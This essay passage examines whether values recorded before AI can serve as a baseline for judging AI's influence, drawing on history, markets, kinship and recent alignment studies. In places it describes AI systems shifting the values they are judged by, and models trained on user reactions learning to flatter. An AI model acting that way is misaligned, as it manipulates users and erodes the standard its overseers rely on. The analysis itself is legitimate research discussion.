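Values also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) mentions culture, institutions and material conditions as causes. It uses the term "performative target shift" for when an AI system changes the values people later use to judge it. A fixed record of values from before AI guards against this, but it also leaves out every later change that AI didn't cause.

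Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model that shows what this could cost. People's values gradually adapt to whatever works best under current conditions, as when an agrarian economy becomes an industrial one. Each person also has an AI assistant, which keeps a record of their values and pulls them back towards it. Leaving out social influence and random change, the model comes down to this:

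change in values = *w* × (conditions − values) + *α* × (record − values)

change in record = *λ* × (values − record)

Here *w* is how quickly people learn from their surroundings, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *λ* is how quickly it updates its record.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that conditions shift by 1 unit a year and *w* is 0.1. Without an assistant, people's values would trail conditions by 10 units. The table shows what happens with an assistant whose pull, *α*, is also 0.1.

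| How quickly the assistant updates its record (*λ*) | How far values trail behind conditions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 units |
| 0.02 | 60 units |
| Never | The gap keeps growing, eventually by half a unit a year |

An assistant that always followed a survey from before AI would be in the bottom row. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk "value lock-in" and favour assistants that adapt. People in their model may not notice the problem, because they keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if the views they share no longer fit current conditions.

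The model applies only if the AI draws people towards the baseline, so it doesn't cover a researcher who only measures change against an old survey. In the model, values are better when they pay off under current conditions, though Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical claim. If conditions reward people for ignoring the harm their trades do to others, it may be better for values to lag behind.

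### Four meanings of "uninfluenced"

Whether pre-AI values are uninfluenced depends on what they are supposed to be free from. There are at least four possibilities, and the following is an attempt to test them against markets and the Church. Neither the classification nor the test is standard in alignment research.

| Free from influence by | Values shaped by markets | Values shaped by the medieval Church |
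|---|---|---|
| Any institution | No | No |
| Any organisation with a stake in the result | Partly | Depends on what counts as the result |
| The AI system being aligned | Yes | Yes |
| Anything the holders would reject if they knew of it | Varies from value to value | Varies, and the history is disputed |

Hardly any values are free from the influence of every institution. The Hadza bought none of their food, but they still had customs about sharing meat. Long before AI, the folk tales people told already varied with how much those people traded. Requiring a record untouched by institutions would exclude all of this evidence and leave nothing to compare an AI system with.

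It is more useful to ask whether an organisation with a stake in the result shaped the values. For a company that used its AI to make people want its products, the answer would be yes. The Church is a harder case because it stood to gain land from families without heirs, but in Henrich's account nobody foresaw how its marriage rules would change people's psychology.

The influence of markets is also only partly deliberate. Nobody set up the Ethiopian livestock markets to make herders more cooperative, but firms in a market have a stake in what people want, and some pay advertisers to change it.

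Any value that predates an AI system is free from that system's influence. This independence is easy to check, and it is the kind that Carroll and colleagues' definition is about. But all older values have it, so it gives us no reason to choose some over others.

We could also ask whether people would still hold a value if they knew where it came from. Someone who likes living far from their cousins may not mind learning that a synod in 506 contributed to that preference. Someone who learns that they respect bankers more than nurses partly because bankers earn more might be embarrassed. But the answer depends on whom we ask. A clan elder in 700 might have been appalled by changes that his descendants are glad of, and their upbringing shaped that approval.

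This test also requires someone to know where the value came from. Researchers still disagree about whether the Church's rules changed European families much, so Europeans cannot yet know for certain what they would be accepting or rejecting.

### One county in 1850 and 1920

An invented American county, loosely based on the ones that Posch and Raz studied, shows why "before AI" is not enough to identify a baseline. In 1850, the county has no railway. When people there split $100 between a neighbour and a stranger, they give the stranger $25 on average, and 70% of families would take in an orphaned nephew. By 1920, still before AI, they sell their grain in distant cities. They now give the stranger $40 on average, but only 50% of families would take in the nephew.

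Suppose AI then comes into wide use in the county and the amount for the stranger settles at $32. People are now $8 less generous to strangers than in 1920, but $7 more generous than in 1850. Both baselines come from before AI, so requiring a pre-AI baseline isn't enough to determine even whether generosity has risen or fallen.

The path version doesn't solve this. If we start from 1850 and ask how values would develop without AI, the answer is $40 if a company builds the railway, and perhaps still $25 if it doesn't. In practice, researchers would use the history that actually happened, including the railway. That is reasonable, but it means accepting whatever effect the railway had on people's values while treating AI's effect as interference.

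A defender of using values from before AI could choose the latest such date rather than one as early as 1850. Most of the people who held those values are still alive and can object if an AI system misreads their values. This is a reason to prefer recent values, but it would apply equally if institutions had influenced them more than older ones. The latest date is also hard to identify, because recommender systems were common well before chatbots, and Carroll and colleagues count them among the AI systems that can change people's preferences.

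### What the baseline still has going for it

A value can have a strange history and still be good. Governments may have taught children arithmetic because they wanted useful clerks, but the arithmetic is still correct. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the alignment problem into a normative part, about which values AI should have, and a technical part, about getting AI to act on them. They say the normative part has received relatively little attention. Choosing a date before AI does not settle the normative part, because it only identifies which values people held at the time.

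Still, the origin of a judgment can be a reason to doubt it if the same process would have produced it whether or not it was right. In Enke's experiment, observers gave more credit to people who earned more for the same amount of work. An observer who learns this has good reason to reconsider that judgment. But an Arsi herder who discovers at a market that a sick cow can ruin its buyer has learned something true, which remains a reason for honesty. Market influence therefore casts doubt on some values but not others, so we have to examine them case by case.

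The best argument for using values recorded before AI as a baseline is probably that an AI system shouldn't be able to change the standard it is judged by, however that standard was formed. Teachers sometimes choose exam questions for bad reasons, but students still shouldn't write their own. If an AI can change what a person wants, it has less need to serve that person well. Using values from before the AI existed prevents this, even if churches and railways helped form them.

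This argument requires only that the values were recorded before the system being tested, so a survey from last year would be enough if the system was not yet in use. A much older baseline would also show changes that accumulate across successive systems. If a company replaces its assistant every few months, each new model might look harmless when compared with values that earlier models had already changed. Comparing each model with values from a fixed earlier date would reveal the accumulated change, but would also include changes with other causes.

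Defenders can also say that older influences were slower than AI and came from more directions. The Church took centuries to widen its ban on cousin marriage, and lords, guilds and neighbours also influenced people during that time. By contrast, a handful of AI systems could soon be talking to most of the world.

The worry about how few AI systems there are seems fair, but the contrast with the past is less clear than it sounds. American families who moved to better-connected counties began choosing different names for their children within a year. The medieval Church made the marriage rules for most of western Europe and could excommunicate people who broke them. Slow change may also be harder to notice and resist than fast change. If speed and concentration are the problem, limiting them directly would make more sense than picking a cutoff date.

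### Whose values the record contains

A baseline also depends on who left a record, and most people in history left none. One new way to study the past is to train a language model only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie, a model trained on English-language books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents, case law and other text published before 1930. Farm labourers wrote very little of this text, and people who spoke no English wrote almost none.

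Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they predicted how an AI model would judge various situations. One situation, taken from a 1936 opinion poll, was a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Half of the players predicted Talkie's judgments and half predicted a modern model's. Before and after the game, players rated on a seven-point scale how much people value being kind, honest and good now, and how much people did a century ago.

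| Average rating of people 100 years ago | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Players with the pre-1930 model | 5.49 | 4.66 |
| Players with the modern model | 5.54 | 5.39 |

At first, both groups thought that people a century ago cared more about being good than people do today. In the group with the old model, this difference later disappeared. Surveys over the decades give little support to such a decline, so people who find pre-AI values attractive may be picturing a kinder past than the one that existed.

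In the experiment, sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes changed what people believed about their ancestors' values, at least for the moment. So if a community used AI to help decide which past values to keep, the AI could influence the baseline too.

Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in the past believed. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, and found that none was fully persuasive yet, though they are improving. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model whose knowledge seems to stop at its cut-off date, since it assigns lower probability to later events than to earlier ones. But far less digitised text is available from before 1913 than modern models learn from.

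More text of the same kind wouldn't fix the bias. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out that most errors from an unrepresentative sample don't shrink as the sample grows. A million more newspapers would give a more precise picture of the people who wrote for newspapers, but not of the wider population.

Language models have a similar skew. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models, in seven languages and for ten countries, and compared the answers with the World Values Survey. On average, the models were more individualistic than the people they were advising, by 0.76 on the study's scale. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. It was larger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, where kinship systems differ most, and it reversed in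 dilemmas about authority at work.

Japan was the exception, with a gap of −0.43. The models' answers were closer to an old stereotype of the country than to what Japanese people now say. Using old books as a baseline could lead to the same mistake, by holding people to values that their society has since abandoned.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier comparison in which five GPT models had values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Most of these countries have highly developed markets and a long history of exposure to the Church. If those institutions helped produce WEIRD values, language models have probably picked up some of those values and are now repeating them to people with a different history. As a baseline, the World Values Survey has an advantage over the written record because it can include people who have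 never published anything.

### Influence through trade and dependence

The history of markets also suggests that AI could change people's values without discussing them. Railways seem to have changed how Americans treated strangers, and AI could have a similar effect by changing whom people trade with and depend on.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment that shows how little this might take. Researchers added simple software agents to a network of people, and the agents only encouraged certain pairs to cooperate. This changed who interacted with whom, and cooperation rose across the network.

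Earlier findings suggest some possible effects of AI, though these are predictions and not results:

- An AI shopping assistant might check the goods, compare sellers and arrange refunds. If Rustagi is right that people learn honesty from markets where cheating is easy, buyers and sellers would then have less reason to learn it.
- People who ask an AI for advice, or for help with a form, may ask their relatives less often. Their ties could then weaken, as ties between Indian villagers did where banks arrived.
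- Automatic translation might work more like a new railway, by letting a small workshop sell to customers in countries whose languages nobody there speaks. That could make people more trusting of strangers.

Carroll and colleagues' definition covers all of these, because it compares how people's values would develop over time with and without the AI, however the difference came about. But they would be hard to detect, because someone who read every conversation with the shopping assistant would find only discussion of shoes and delivery dates.

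A trial that gave the assistant to some people and not to others could miss most of the effect too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a town give strangers $40 out of $100 before shopping assistants arrive. Two years later, users give $33 and non-users give $35, because local traders have changed how they deal with everyone. If the assistants caused the whole change, they lowered giving by $7 among users and $5 among non-users, but comparing the two groups would show only the $2 difference. Researchers would have to compare whole towns with and without the assistants.

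### Alternatives to a baseline

One alternative is to use the whole historical record instead of a single date. *ProgressGym* (Qiu et al., 2024) describes tools for training AI on how values have changed, including nine centuries of text and 18 language models trained on text from different periods. The tasks are to keep up with changing values, predict the next change, and manage the feedback between people's values and those of AI systems. This avoids freezing values in one year, but someone still has to decide which past changes were progress. That is easy for the end of slavery but harder for the invented county, where people came to give more to strangers and take in fewer orphans.

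We could also judge how values change instead of how far they have moved. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed and resistant to manipulation, that people endorse on reflection, and that leave them more capable. By these standards, a trader who copies an honest neighbour because honesty seems to work has changed in an acceptable way, but someone who gives up a marriage because the Church threatens excommunication has not. A rule based on dates would treat both changes the same because both happened before AI.

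Choices alone, however, are a poor guide to why people change their minds, according to Keswani and colleagues. In their kidney study, some people came to base their choices on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. A person who stops considering how much a patient used to drink may have decided that it shouldn't matter, or may be tired of the task.

History has also shaped the standards people use to judge whether a change in values is good. People in WEIRD societies may think that individuals should examine their values and decide for themselves. In societies with intensive kinship, people may care more about whether their family approves of the change.

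A third approach is to align AI with people's aspirations instead of their behaviour. Rodemann and colleagues favour training AI on explicit principles, because people are better at stating sensible rules than at following them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum standard for all AI systems, which is to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A system could write a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but couldn't invent a customer's testimonial. They argue that people say they want accuracy but often reward an AI for agreeing with them, so training on people's reactions teaches it to flatter.

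This would handle the flattery problem better than an old survey could. But outside influences shape aspirations too, and one part of the standard closely resembles the impersonal prosociality that markets and loose kinship may have encouraged. Kazeev and Phan want AI to support laws that apply to everyone in the same way, and not to assist nepotistic hiring, even where it is normal. Someone from a society with tight kinship might see finding a job for a cousin as a duty.

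Kazeev and Phan reply that anyone can check whether rules apply predictably and impersonally, regardless of local opinion, and that the rule of law is a strong predictor of prosperity. This is a serious argument for their standard, but measuring impersonality doesn't show how much weight it should have against loyalty to relatives, and somebody still has to choose the minimum for everyone.

None of these approaches would do much about a shopping assistant that changes values by changing the market. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning institutions and AI systems at the same time. It describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender system, then a daily user count for the company, and finally quarterly revenue in the market. Fixing only the recommender system would leave the company with the same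 reason to distort it again.

They also want a richer way to describe what people value, so that designers can distinguish a change of mind that someone would endorse from drift caused by outside pressure. Designers can't tell a desire for company from an addiction to scrolling if they have only a record of which options people chose.

Their approach fits the history of markets and kinship better than the others do, because it treats institutions as part of what shapes people. It is also the furthest from being put into practice, and they describe the richer models of value it requires as "still mostly theoretical". A company can retrain a model in months, but nobody has the authority to redesign a whole market, and an organisation that acquired that authority would have a large stake in the result. People would also have to choose the new rules using values that the existing market helped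 to form. For example, before they could write rules to protect care within families, they would have to agree on whether the decline of that care was a loss.
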